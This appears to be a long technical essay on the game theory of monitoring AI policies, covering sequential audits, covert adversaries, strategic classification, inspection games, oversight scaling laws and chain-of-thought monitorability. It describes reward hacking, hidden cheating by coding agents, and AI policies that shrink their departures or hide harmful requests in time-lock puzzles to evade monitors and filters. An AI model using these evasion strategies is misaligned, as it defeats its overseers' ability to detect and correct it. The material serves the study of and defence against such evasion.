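Harris and colleagues write β* for the highest achievable value of the fraction, which here is about 0.93. For the best policy, E[r] − β* · D is exactly zero, and for every other policy it is zero or less. The best policy therefore also maximizes E[r] − β* · D, which is the ordinary training objective with a drift penalty. That problem has a known solution:

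π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β*) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy is the reference policy with each response made more or less likely according to its reward. In the example, exp(1/0.93) is about 2.9 and exp(−0.1/0.93) is about 0.90, the same multipliers as in the monitor's test.

Harris and colleagues call β* the "shadow price of distinguishability". In the example, each nat of evidence that the policy gives away adds 0.93 to its reward, and it can give away 4.6 nats, for a total gain of 4.3. β* doesn't depend on α. If the monitor had to keep false alarms to one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the policy could give away 13.8 nats and gain about 12.8, which is only three times as much for a limit ten thousand times stricter.

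### Why the policy cannot do better against this test

So far the monitor has tested for the exact policy it faced, but at the equilibrium it tests for the tilted policy regardless of which policy is running. Because of the tilt, each response multiplies the ratio by exp(r/β*), so the logarithm of the ratio is the policy's total reward divided by β*. The monitor raises the alarm when the total reward reaches 4.3.

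Any policy that makes a profit therefore gains about the same amount. One that takes the forbidden action half the time reaches 4.3 after 9 or 10 responses, and one that takes it in 10% of responses needs about 426 responses. A policy that always takes it is stopped at its fifth response and gains 5 because of the overshoot. Harris and colleagues prove that, in general, every policy the test can detect gains about β* · log(1/α). With many different prompts, the match between evidence and reward holds only on average.

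The figure of 1.5 responses for the boldest policy therefore applies to a monitor that tests for that policy. Such a monitor would be easy to fool, because a single ordinary response has probability zero under the policy it tests for and would set the ratio to zero permanently.

The equilibrium test can also miss misbehavior. A policy that takes the action in 8% of responses misbehaves 60% more often than the reference policy, but it loses 0.012 per response on average, so the evidence against it tends to shrink and the monitor may never reject. The test limits how much a policy can gain by its own measure of reward, which may differ from the harm it does to others.

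### An audit of two language models

Harris and colleagues tested the theory on a form of commercial cheating. A company that hosts openly available models and charges by the token (a short chunk of text that models read and write) could secretly retrain a model to ramble. An auditor would want to detect this from the responses.

They used two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with one prompt, "Once upon a time". The reward was the story's length, shifted so that the original model averaged slightly below zero. They call the size of this shift the margin, and it corresponds to the loss of 0.045 in the example above.

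Finding β* for a language model takes repeated training. Harris and colleagues pick a value of β, train a policy with that drift penalty, and estimate E[r] − β · D from its responses. A positive result means β is too low and a negative one means it is too high, so each round halves the remaining range. The company and the auditor ran this search separately. The auditor knew the original model and the incentive but never saw the company's retrained model.

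The experiment ran three tests for 100 trials each, with α set at 5%. The first used the company's actual policy as the suspect, which a real auditor could not do. The second used the policy that the auditor had trained. The third, a mixture test, averaged the ratios for a grid of policies trained with different drift penalties. Each cell gives the average number of stories before detection, then the false alarm rate.

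| Model and margin | Company's own policy as suspect | Auditor's trained policy as suspect | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 0.1 | 1.00; 0% | 1.08; 0% | 1.02; 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.01 | 2.49; 4% | 6.61; 6% | 20.36; 20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.1 | 1.89; 3% | 5.31; 1% | 9.47; 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 0.2 | 1.75; 4% | 4.40; 3% | 6.23; 9% |

The auditor's test detected the Llama policies within about seven stories and kept false alarms near or below the limit (six in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 5%). It detected them sooner when margins were larger, as the theory predicts, because a policy that loses more by behaving normally has an incentive to depart further from normal.

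Two results fit the theory less well. With Llama, the auditor's test took about two and a half times as long as the test that knew the company's policy, although both searches found the same β. The theory predicts nearly equal times for two perfectly tilted policies. The most likely explanation is that training only approximates the tilt, so two runs with the same target produce different policies.

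The mixture test's false alarm rate should also have stayed below 5%, because an average of fair bets is itself a fair bet. But it raised 20 false alarms in 100 trials, which is far too many to be due to chance and suggests that some condition of the proof failed in practice. The software that scored the stories may have calculated slightly different probabilities from the software that wrote them.

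The experiment also made the auditor's task easy. Each response was a whole story of hundreds of tokens, which gave the auditor a lot of evidence, and length is about the most visible thing a policy could change.

### When waiting costs nothing

The finite limit on the policy's gain depends on the policy losing reward whenever it behaves like the reference policy. Harris and colleagues assume this, and note that otherwise the policy could behave that way forever and collect unlimited reward.

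The limit weakens well before that point. If each ordinary response in the example lowers the policy's gain by 0.06 instead of 0.1, the best rate of misconduct falls to 6.4%, detection takes about 2,500 responses, and the total gain rises from 4.3 to about 19. If the loss per ordinary response falls to about 0.053, the reference policy breaks even and the limit disappears.

Smaller departures gain more in total for the same reason that they are hard to detect. When a policy halves a small departure, it halves its extra reward per response but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. The monitor then takes about four times as long to stop it, so the policy gains about twice as much in total. Only a penalty for waiting keeps the policy from shrinking its departure further.

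*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) analyzes what a patient adversary can achieve. In its model, a system behaves normally until some unknown moment, when an adversary adds a steady drift to a randomly fluctuating signal. The monitor uses CuSum, a relative of Wald's test in which earlier normal behavior never counts in the adversary's favor. Its false alarms must be at least γ apart on average. Damage is the size of the drift times the time until detection.

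For a fixed drift, the time to detection grows only with the logarithm of γ. An adversary who knows γ can do much more damage by shrinking the drift as γ grows. The most damaging drift is about 1/√γ, and the damage it does grows in proportion to √γ. With one false alarm allowed per million time units, a drift of 0.001 would go undetected for about 563,000 units on average and do damage of about 563. The adversary then lasts more than half the monitor's average time to a false alarm, so an alarm is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, extended the analysis to separate observations, which are closer to a series of model responses, and again found that the classical formula for detection time fails.

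The right model for an AI system depends on what the system's ordinary work earns. A company that has paid to retrain a model needs to recover the expense, so waiting costs it money. The coding agent from the first section also earns reward for honest work, so it has no reason to hurry. The patient adversary is probably the better model for such an agent, and its total gain has no fixed ceiling. Its gain per unit of time still falls as monitoring continues. For example, damage of 563 over 563,000 units of time averages 0.001 per unit.

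### What the monitor has to know

Wald's test requires the probability of each response under both policies. A company that runs its own models can calculate these, but an outside customer usually sees only the text. Some tests need only the text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of responses from a commercial service with a sample from the published model, and flagged 11 of 31 services for less than a dollar each. A sequential audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) needed about 28 queries to detect a service that had mixed in a model of a different size from the same family, and about 68 for a different model. Sampling temperature controls how random the responses are, and when only that changed, the audit detected the change within 200 queries less than 1% of the time. Text-only monitors seem to detect large departures well, but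 they may miss the small ones that a patient adversary would choose.

Designing the equilibrium monitor also requires knowing what the policy is rewarded for, since this determines the suspect. Suppose the monitor in the example wrongly tests for a policy that takes the forbidden action half the time. Each ordinary response then cuts the ratio almost in half, so against the 14.7% policy the ratio drifts toward zero and the monitor will probably never reject.

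A monitor without a good guess about the suspect's behavior can estimate it from the responses as they arrive. One method in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) estimates the rate of some behavior from the responses so far and uses the estimate to score only the next response. Because the estimate never draws on the response it is about to score, the bet remains fair and the false alarm guarantee still holds. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar approach to detect companies that overstate how many tokens they have used. Its test assumes nothing about how they misreport, and its guarantee depends only on the amount. Learning takes time. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a test meant to catch arbitrarily small departures must take longer for some of them than the basic formula gives, though the extra factor grows very slowly.

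The remaining requirement is a trusted reference policy. Even a known model doesn't behave identically on every machine, because rounding depends on how the computer groups its calculations. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, always chose its most likely next token, and still produced 80 different outputs. In the paper's own method, the company and the auditor share the random seed used to sample tokens. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, so almost no ordinary randomness is left to mask a substituted model. The method could detect a crudely compressed copy of a model almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

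Agrawal and colleagues show that when a monitor must accept a range of behavior as innocent, the limit on a policy's gain depends on its distance from the nearest innocent policy. Suppose the monitor in the example must also tolerate systems that take the forbidden action in up to 8% of responses. The best gain then rises from 4.3 to about 18. At a tolerance of 9.1%, a policy can break even without ever looking suspicious, and at a slightly higher tolerance its gain is unlimited. This resembles reaching the security margin in the forensic game.

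These audits check whether a company is running the model it advertises, using a published model as the reference. A developer that suspects its own newly trained model must instead use one of the imperfect substitutes from the last section, such as an earlier version of the model.

### When the alarm doesn't end the game

In the game, an alarm stops the policy immediately and permanently, but real operators are slower. If another 100 responses go through before a reviewer acts, a policy that always takes the forbidden action gains 100 more, far more than the 4.3 it could gain before the alarm. Each time an operator investigates, finds nothing and restarts the monitor from zero, the policy can gain another 4.3. A monitor that reads a random tenth of responses collects evidence a tenth as fast, so the policy can gain ten times as much.

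All of these totals add up many small rewards, which makes sense only if no single response matters much. If one forbidden action does irreparable damage, the monitor stops the 14.7% policy too late. On average, that policy takes its first forbidden action after about seven responses, and it will have taken about ten forbidden actions by the time the monitor stops it. The monitor can't reject at the first forbidden action either, because the reference policy has a 64% chance of taking the action at least once in 20 responses.

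If the reference policy never takes the action, the monitor can reject at the first occurrence without risking a false alarm, but the damage has already happened. A low limit on total gain gives no protection here, because the policy needs only one success.

Errors of this kind come up in ordinary work. *SecondChance* (2026) tests whether AI agents can repair their own mistakes. It followed 30 runs step by step, in tasks where models operate software by calling functions. In the nine where it located the point after which repair became impossible, that point was always the mistaken action itself. Another 14 errors could still be fixed at the end of the run. But agents restored a record they had deleted in only 2 of 60 attempts, even with a known fix and a plan.

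A guarantee about averages over time has the same weakness. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, which implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1/2 on the first response, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. Over 1,000 responses the average chance is about 0.65% and still falling, but the chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is 1 in 1,001. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterward.

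Plaut and colleagues therefore measure the total chance of catastrophe and let the agent ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. But if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones and the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, both the chance of doing worse than the mentor and the rate of asking can fall toward zero.

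The mentor helps because the advice arrives before the action. A monitor can have the same advantage if it reviews each dangerous action and can block it, but it must judge the action on the evidence it has at the time. If it misses 5% of catastrophic attempts, a policy's first attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, however much the monitor would have learned from watching longer. Plaut and colleagues' agent also asks for help whenever it is in an unfamiliar situation. A policy trained to draw fewer flags has no incentive to ask, so the developer would have to decide which actions need review and prevent the policy from taking them without it.

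## Who wins if one side adapts last or is more capable?

The side that adapts last usually has the advantage, because it can adjust to the other side's fixed strategy. When the policy adapts last, a developer can offset much of that advantage by choosing a monitor with the policy's response in mind. Greater capability also helps, but whether it helps the monitor or the policy more depends on the task.

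In the last two sections, the monitor and the policy both played equilibrium strategies. In practice, a developer often builds a monitor, trains a policy against it for thousands of steps, and revises the monitor later, if at all.

### Planning for the response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) analyzes what happens when people can see a decision rule and change themselves to satisfy it. For example, pupils from homes with many books tend to do well at school, but if a school admitted pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

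In their game, a player called the Jury commits to a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each input. A second player, the Contestant, sees the rule and may alter the input at a cost. The Contestant receives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it gains from getting a rejected input accepted only if the alteration costs less than 2. The Jury's payoff is the share of inputs it classifies correctly, where the correct answer is the one for the original input.

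Suppose a monitor scores an agent's work for soundness from 0 to 10, and sound work scores above 6 before the agent polishes it. Raising the score by one point takes the agent one unit of effort, and passing is worth two units to it. If the monitor passes everything that scores at least 6, work that started above 4 gets through. If the bar is 8 instead, only work that started above 6 gets through, as the developer wanted, so the agent gains nothing from moving last.

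The higher bar works only if all agents respond by polishing their work, and if the same gain in score takes each of them the same effort. An honest agent whose work scores 7 now has to polish it too, or the monitor raises a false alarm. If dishonest agents can polish with half the effort, work that started at just over 4 passes again, and no bar can pass all the sound work while rejecting the rest.

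Hardt and colleagues found a fast way to calculate a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change has the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where x is the original input and y is the altered one. In the simplest case, where each feature has its own cost of change, the rule gives no weight to features that cost nothing to change. A spammer can easily lengthen a message, but deleting the link to the malware defeats the message's purpose. This favors monitoring a coding agent through features it can't change without failing the task.

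Finding even a close approximation to the best rule has been proved NP-hard for cost functions in general, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the problem as intractable.

They also tested their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of which were spam. They calculated how spammers would respond to each classifier and deliberately gave their algorithm inaccurate costs. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers could alter their tips only slightly. Because they calculated the spammers' responses instead of observing them, the experiment is better evidence that the method tolerates inaccurate costs than that it would stop real spammers.

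Hiding the rule is an unreliable alternative. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from decisions. According to *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), a Jury that hides its rule also no longer knows what the Contestant thinks the rule is, so methods that assume the Contestant responds to the true rule can go wrong.

A policy in training can adapt to a monitor without seeing its code, because each penalty carries some information about what the monitor flags. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) notes that the right equilibrium concept depends on the order in which the players reveal information. By that standard, a monitor whose verdicts feed into the reward has moved first, even if the developer keeps its workings secret.

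### Training against a monitor that never changes

If nobody plans for the response, detection can collapse. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, calculated by how much. A Neyman–Pearson detector catches as many abnormal users as it can within a fixed limit on false alarms. In their game, an attacker intercepts the messages that abnormal users send and changes their distribution. The attacker wants to minimize

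detection rate + β · D(altered‖original)

where D is the KL divergence and β is the price of distortion. (Hu and colleagues write λ for this price, but β matches the drift penalty in the first section.)

A passive detector keeps using the test it designed for unaltered messages. The attacker's best strategy is to multiply the probability of every message that the detector would flag by e^(−1/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the detector originally caught a share d of abnormal messages, it now catches

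d · e^(−1/β) / (d · e^(−1/β) + 1 − d)

A detector that initially caught 90% catches 77% if β is 1, 55% if β is 0.5, and 6% if β is 0.2. The attacker formally moves first in this game, but the detector gains nothing from moving second because it does not respond to what the attacker has done.

The same formula describes a policy trained with both a monitor penalty and a drift penalty, as long as flagged and unflagged misconduct earn the same task reward. The exponent is then −λ/β, where λ is the penalty per flag and β is the strength of the drift penalty. So if training finds the best response, doubling the monitor penalty hides as much misconduct as halving the drift penalty.

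Hu and colleagues applied their theory to 25,193 records of network connections, using only whether each log-in failed. Log-ins failed in about 97% of intrusions and 29% of normal connections. A detector that flags every failed log-in would catch 97% of unaltered intrusions, but by the formula it would catch only 16% if β were 0.2. Intruders' log-ins would then fail less often than normal users' do, so a defender who noticed could reverse the rule and flag successful log-ins. An attacker who expected that would lower the failure rate only to about 29%, like the forger who matches the genuine frequency.

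The proactive detector takes the attacker's incentives into account when it updates its beliefs from the altered messages. It does better than the passive detector but worse than a detector that faces no attacker. In simulations with repeated messages, both the proactive and passive detectors eventually sorted users correctly, but the proactive one caught intruders sooner and took longer to get rid of false alarms.

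### When both sides train in turn

A developer can also keep retraining the monitor as the policy changes. The best-studied system of this kind is the generative adversarial network, which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced to produce realistic images. One neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. Another, the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image came from the real data rather than the generator. The two train alternately, the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and the generator to fool the discriminator.

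For a given generator, the best discriminator assigns to each image the probability

p / (p + q)

where p is how likely the image is in the real data and q is how likely the generator is to produce it. In the camera example from the forensic game, genuine blocks carry the trace 30% of the time and the forger's blocks carry it 10% of the time. The best discriminator gives a block with the trace a 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 75% chance of being genuine, and a block without it about 44%. The generator can therefore improve by adding traces. When it reaches 30%, both figures are 50% and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only equilibrium if both networks can represent any function.

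Whether the two sides reach the equilibrium depends partly on how far each moves at a time. Suppose the generator in the camera example responds fully to the first discriminator and puts the trace in every block, since blocks with the trace score highest. The updated discriminator gives a block with the trace only a 23% chance of being genuine and a block without it a 100% chance, so the generator removes the trace from every block. The generator responds to the next discriminator by putting the trace back in every block, and the cycle continues forever, with the advantage always going to the side that moved last.

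Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges if the generator takes small steps and the discriminator is always optimal. They warn that a generator trained for too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse into producing nearly the same output every time. A developer who updates a monitor only after each complete training run lets the system take large steps between updates, and may similarly see one evasion replace another.

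A generator can reduce the discriminator to guessing without matching the real data. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a discriminator of limited size can't distinguish the full distribution from the output of a generator that repeats a long enough fixed list of real samples. The list's length needs to grow only roughly in proportion to the discriminator's number of parameters.

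Suppose a monitor can choose among a million fixed tests, each of which passes or fails a single item. A random list of about 3,800 genuine items has a 99% chance of matching the full genuine distribution to within five percentage points on every test. A forger who keeps repeating that list will look genuine to this monitor, although a monitor that remembered earlier items would notice the repetition. Arora and colleagues note that giving the discriminator more samples doesn't help, because its size is what limits it. They also proved that a generator built from a moderate number of smaller networks can bring every discriminator of a given size close to guessing, whatever the target distribution is.

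A policy that stops triggering its monitor during training may match honest behavior only in the ways that monitor can check. A held-out monitor, whose verdicts the developer never uses in training or selection, may still detect a difference if it is larger than the training monitor or uses other features.

### The option of behaving well

A coding agent can do the work honestly instead of cheating, so a penalty for flagged cheating can lead to better behavior as well as better disguises. Counterfeiters and image generators don't have that option, because a counterfeiter can't make genuine banknotes and an image generator can succeed only by producing something that passes for real.

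Removing the open cheats raises the shares of both honest responses and hidden cheats, as in the first section's example of filtering out catchable schemers. On hard tasks where honest work tends to fail, hidden cheating also earns more reward than honest work, so its share grows faster.

Research on strategic classification separates gaming, which changes only the score, from improvement, which changes what the score is supposed to measure. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) shows that the two can interact. In the paper's model, a writer decides how much of a text to leave to a language model and how thoroughly to edit out the features that an AI-text detector looks for. The paper proves that a detector can lead some writers to use the language model more. A writer who used it sparingly because of its clichés may find heavier use worthwhile if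 the detector forces them to remove clichés anyway. Other writers respond by using the language model less and produce worse texts, because they lose strengths that the detector doesn't measure.

In the model, the feature that the detector penalizes reliably falls. Jagadeesan and colleagues found a similar pattern in scientific abstracts, where words typical of language models became common and then declined. They prove that writers who respond perversely can exist, but they don't estimate how common such writers are. An AI monitor's flag rate could fall while misconduct stays the same or increases, so a developer needs another way to measure misconduct.

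### How much inspection is enough?

When the watched party can behave well, the monitor only has to make violations not worth the risk, which doesn't require catching every one. Inspection games, which researchers have used to model smuggling and other illegal acts, can be used to calculate how often the monitor must check.

Suppose an undetected violation gains g compared with behaving well, and being caught costs L. The monitor inspects a share i of all actions and detects a violation in an inspected action with probability t. A violation then gains, on average,

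(1 − i·t) · g − i·t · L

The expected payoff from a violation is zero or less once i·t reaches g/(g + L). If g is 1 and L is 9, the monitor must catch at least 10% of violations. If t is below 10%, the monitor deters nothing even if it inspects every action. The table shows the share of actions the monitor must inspect for different values of t and L, with g equal to 1.

| Detection rate t | Being caught costs 1 | Being caught costs 9 | Being caught costs 99 |
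|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53% | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | not enough | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | not enough | not enough | 20% |

Whether a monitor deters cheating depends on how often it catches the best-disguised violation that the policy can produce. A monitor that catches 95% of open cheats and 5% of hidden ones has a high average detection rate on a test set full of open cheats. But if the penalty for being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, it deters only the open ones.

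False alarms make deterrence harder because they punish good behavior. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a class of inspection games with both false alarms and missed violations. In the example with L equal to 9, suppose the monitor flags 5% of the innocent actions it inspects and a false alarm also brings a loss of 9. Under full inspection, an honest system then loses 0.45 on average, and the detection rate needed for deterrence rises from 10% to 14.5%.

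### Why it helps to commit to a rate

The reading game in the first section was an inspection game with g = 1, L = 2 and perfect detection. Without commitment, the monitor read a third of the tasks, and the agent cheated on a quarter of all tasks, just often enough to make reading worthwhile.

A weaker monitor does worse in this equilibrium. If it detects only half of the cheats it reads, it has to read two-thirds of the tasks to remove the agent's incentive to cheat. Each reading also prevents half as much damage, so reading isn't worthwhile until the agent cheats twice as often, on half of the tasks. The monitor's average loss rises from 1 to 2.

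Committing to an inspection rate slightly above two-thirds still stops the cheating and cuts the loss to about two-thirds of a point per task. A committed monitor inspects at that rate whether or not any particular inspection is likely to find something.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the same effect when an inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over time. Michael Maschler observed that an inspector who commits to a random schedule can use essentially the same inspection probabilities as one who doesn't, but the inspected party then obeys the rules with certainty as long as inspections remain. The inspector needs a randomizing device that others can verify, such as a roulette wheel. The inspected party can't make a similar commitment because it can't openly announce that it will break the rules.

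The condition "as long as inspections remain" matters because an agent that can tell when the day's inspection budget has run out can safely cheat until the next day. Deciding whether to inspect each task by an independent random draw avoids this problem, although the number of inspections then varies from day to day. The developer also has to commit to acting on what the monitor finds, because L is zero if an alarm has no consequences.

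### What a trained policy can lose

During training, being caught only reduces reward. In the first section's example, hidden or open cheating earned 1, honest work averaged 0.6, and a flag subtracted λ. Cheating therefore earns 0.4 more than honest work if it is missed and λ − 0.4 less if it is caught. The two break even at a detection rate of 0.4/λ, which is 40% if λ is 1 and 4% if λ is 10.

False alarms limit how far raising λ can substitute for a better detector. In the same example, the monitor flagged 5% of hidden cheats and wrongly flagged 10% of honest attempts. A larger penalty therefore reduces the average reward for honest attempts more than for hidden cheats, so no value of λ makes honesty the better-rewarded strategy.

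If the monitor flagged 12% of hidden cheats instead, the penalty λ would have to exceed 20. At that level, honest work would score about −1.4 on average, so an agent would do better by handing in nothing, which scores 0 because it earns no reward and draws no flags. A large penalty produces honest work only if the monitor flags the best-disguised cheats clearly more often than it flags honest work.

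A reward formula is also a form of commitment, because the developer writes the monitor penalty into the training code and the policy then adapts to it. The developer doesn't need to announce the inspection rate, since it already affects the rewards the policy receives. But if the policy rarely cheats and the monitor rarely inspects, training may include too few caught cheats to discourage cheating.

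After deployment, being caught might lead the developer to shut the system down, retrain it or restrict its access. The threat of these consequences doesn't deter a policy whose behavior doesn't depend on them, though inspection can still remove a bad policy or supply examples for retraining it. A policy that does reason about consequences might have goals that depend on continuing its work, in which case L could be large. If it expects to lose nothing beyond the gain from the cheat, L is zero and only certain detection would deter it. A developer usually doesn't know which kind of policy it has, so it is risky to choose a low inspection rate on the assumption that the threat of being caught will deter cheating.

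### When the policy is more capable than the monitor

So far t has been a fixed number, but it probably falls if the policy is much more capable than the monitor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how capability affects contests between AI systems. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to defeat oversight Houdini. Each model has an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

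1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, a deficit of 200 points gives the Guard 24%, and a deficit of 400 gives it 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different models. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off when more capability no longer helps. The slope of the line is the number of points of game rating a model gains for each extra point of general capability.

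The experiments used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them through discussion and votes. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the Guard decides who is right. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a working program so that one particular input triggers it, and the Guard looks for signs of tampering. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

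| Game | Guard's skill as general capability rises | Houdini's skill as general capability rises | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, with the steeper slope | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate does best partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, so its 51.7% is barely better than chance. The slopes for Debate come from one set of questions. Two other sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, neither side did much better as it became more capable.

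Backdoor Code is the game most like monitoring a coding agent, and its slopes look the worst for the monitor. But the steep Houdini slope reflects programming skill more than skill at deception. More capable Houdinis won more often because they wrote more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from less capable models.

The success rates assume that developers use the best number of steps in nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general capability but only 300 points above it in skill at the game, and both slopes are 1. Overseeing it directly succeeds 15% of the time. Nesting helps here because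 the Guard would have a 200-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general capability. With an intermediate model halfway up, the overseer at each step is only 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, so both steps succeed about 18% of the time. A third step lowers the total to 16%.

The estimates for a 400-point gap go beyond the data, since the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, well behind current models. The experiments also tested single steps of oversight, and the calculation assumes that each success yields a trustworthy overseer for the next step. The models played Houdini because a prompt told them to, and a policy that has trained against its monitor would probably evade it better than these results suggest.

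The differences between the games are probably more reliable than the percentages. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from extra capability than Houdini does. A developer could also close the general capability gap by using the policy as its own monitor, but this raises separate problems of trust.

### Filters that can't do the model's computation

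A monitor may also be weaker because it has less time to compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, an attacker can get harmful prompts past any filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The attacker puts a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. Wherever an innocent writer could have chosen any of several words, the attacker chooses the one that encodes the next part of the puzzle. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but the filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

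Another of their results concerns filters that read the model's answers. For any model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a definition of harm under which the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers, even if it runs longer than the model. Both results depend on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

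The theorems rule out a filter guaranteed to work on every possible model, but they don't show that filters fail on the models developers train. Ball and colleagues built their models to open puzzles and follow the hidden instructions. They acknowledge that these models may be contrived, but argue that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed like an edge case.

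That is a good reason to worry about someone who deliberately builds or tampers with a model, but a weaker reason to expect the same behavior from ordinary training. Training would have to produce the whole scheme at once by chance, because a partial code that hides nothing would earn no extra reward.

The results also cover only filters that check prompts and answers. A monitor that reads the chain of thought might detect a model solving the puzzle, provided the model writes out its steps there.

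## How much can a chain of thought tell a monitor, and can training make it tell more?

A chain of thought helps a monitor only if it carries information about the model's behavior that the prompt doesn't already give. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues derived a limit on how much it can help in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). They also found that rewarding informative reasoning stopped small models from learning to hide most of their cheating. Much of the benefit came from the models cheating less, and a smaller part from the monitor catching more.

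### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the coding agent cheats in half of its attempts at a task. Its reasoning mentions the expected test results in 60% of the attempts where it cheats and in 40% of the others. Before reading, a monitor should put the chance of cheating at 50%. A mention raises the chance to 60%, and the absence of one lowers it to 40%. The mutual information is the average KL divergence of the monitor's estimate after reading from its estimate before. Here it is the same with or without a mention:

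0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats

If the agent mentioned the results every time it cheated and never otherwise, the mutual information would be 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. If the agent mentioned them equally often whether or not it cheated, the mutual information would be zero.

Anwar and colleagues write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought, O for the output and Y for the attribute the monitor looks for, such as whether the code works only on the listed tests. The key quantity is I(Y;Z|X), the mutual information between the attribute and the reasoning for a given prompt, averaged over prompts. Fixing the prompt matters because hard tasks may lead to both longer reasoning and more cheating. Once the task's difficulty is known, the length adds no information about cheating.

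The framework assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. A perfect monitor of outputs would therefore do at least as well as a perfect monitor of reasoning. Real monitors can still do better with the reasoning, because a sentence in which the model says it is taking a shortcut is easier to recognize than the shortcut in a long program. The assumption excludes attributes of the model rather than of its output, such as its motives or whether it has noticed it is being tested.

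### The limit on accuracy

Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y;Z|X))

With 0.02 nats of mutual information, the square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so reading the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points.

The gain can't be negative because an ideal monitor can always ignore the reasoning. The gain also has an upper limit because an ideal monitor guesses the most likely value of Y, so a chain of thought can improve its guesses only as far as it shifts the probabilities of the possible values. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total shift to the square root of twice the KL divergence. Averaging over all the chains of thought turns the KL divergence into mutual information.

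In the example, the monitor's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, half the increase the bound allows. The proof counts both the rise in the probability of "cheating" and the equal fall in the probability of "honest", although only one of them can improve the guess. Counting the shift once gives a tighter limit of √(I/2), or 10 points, which the example reaches.

The 0.02 nats in the example are about 0.03 bits, and high accuracy takes far more. For an attribute present in half of cases, Anwar and colleagues calculate that a monitor needs at least 0.12 bits to be right 70% of the time, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

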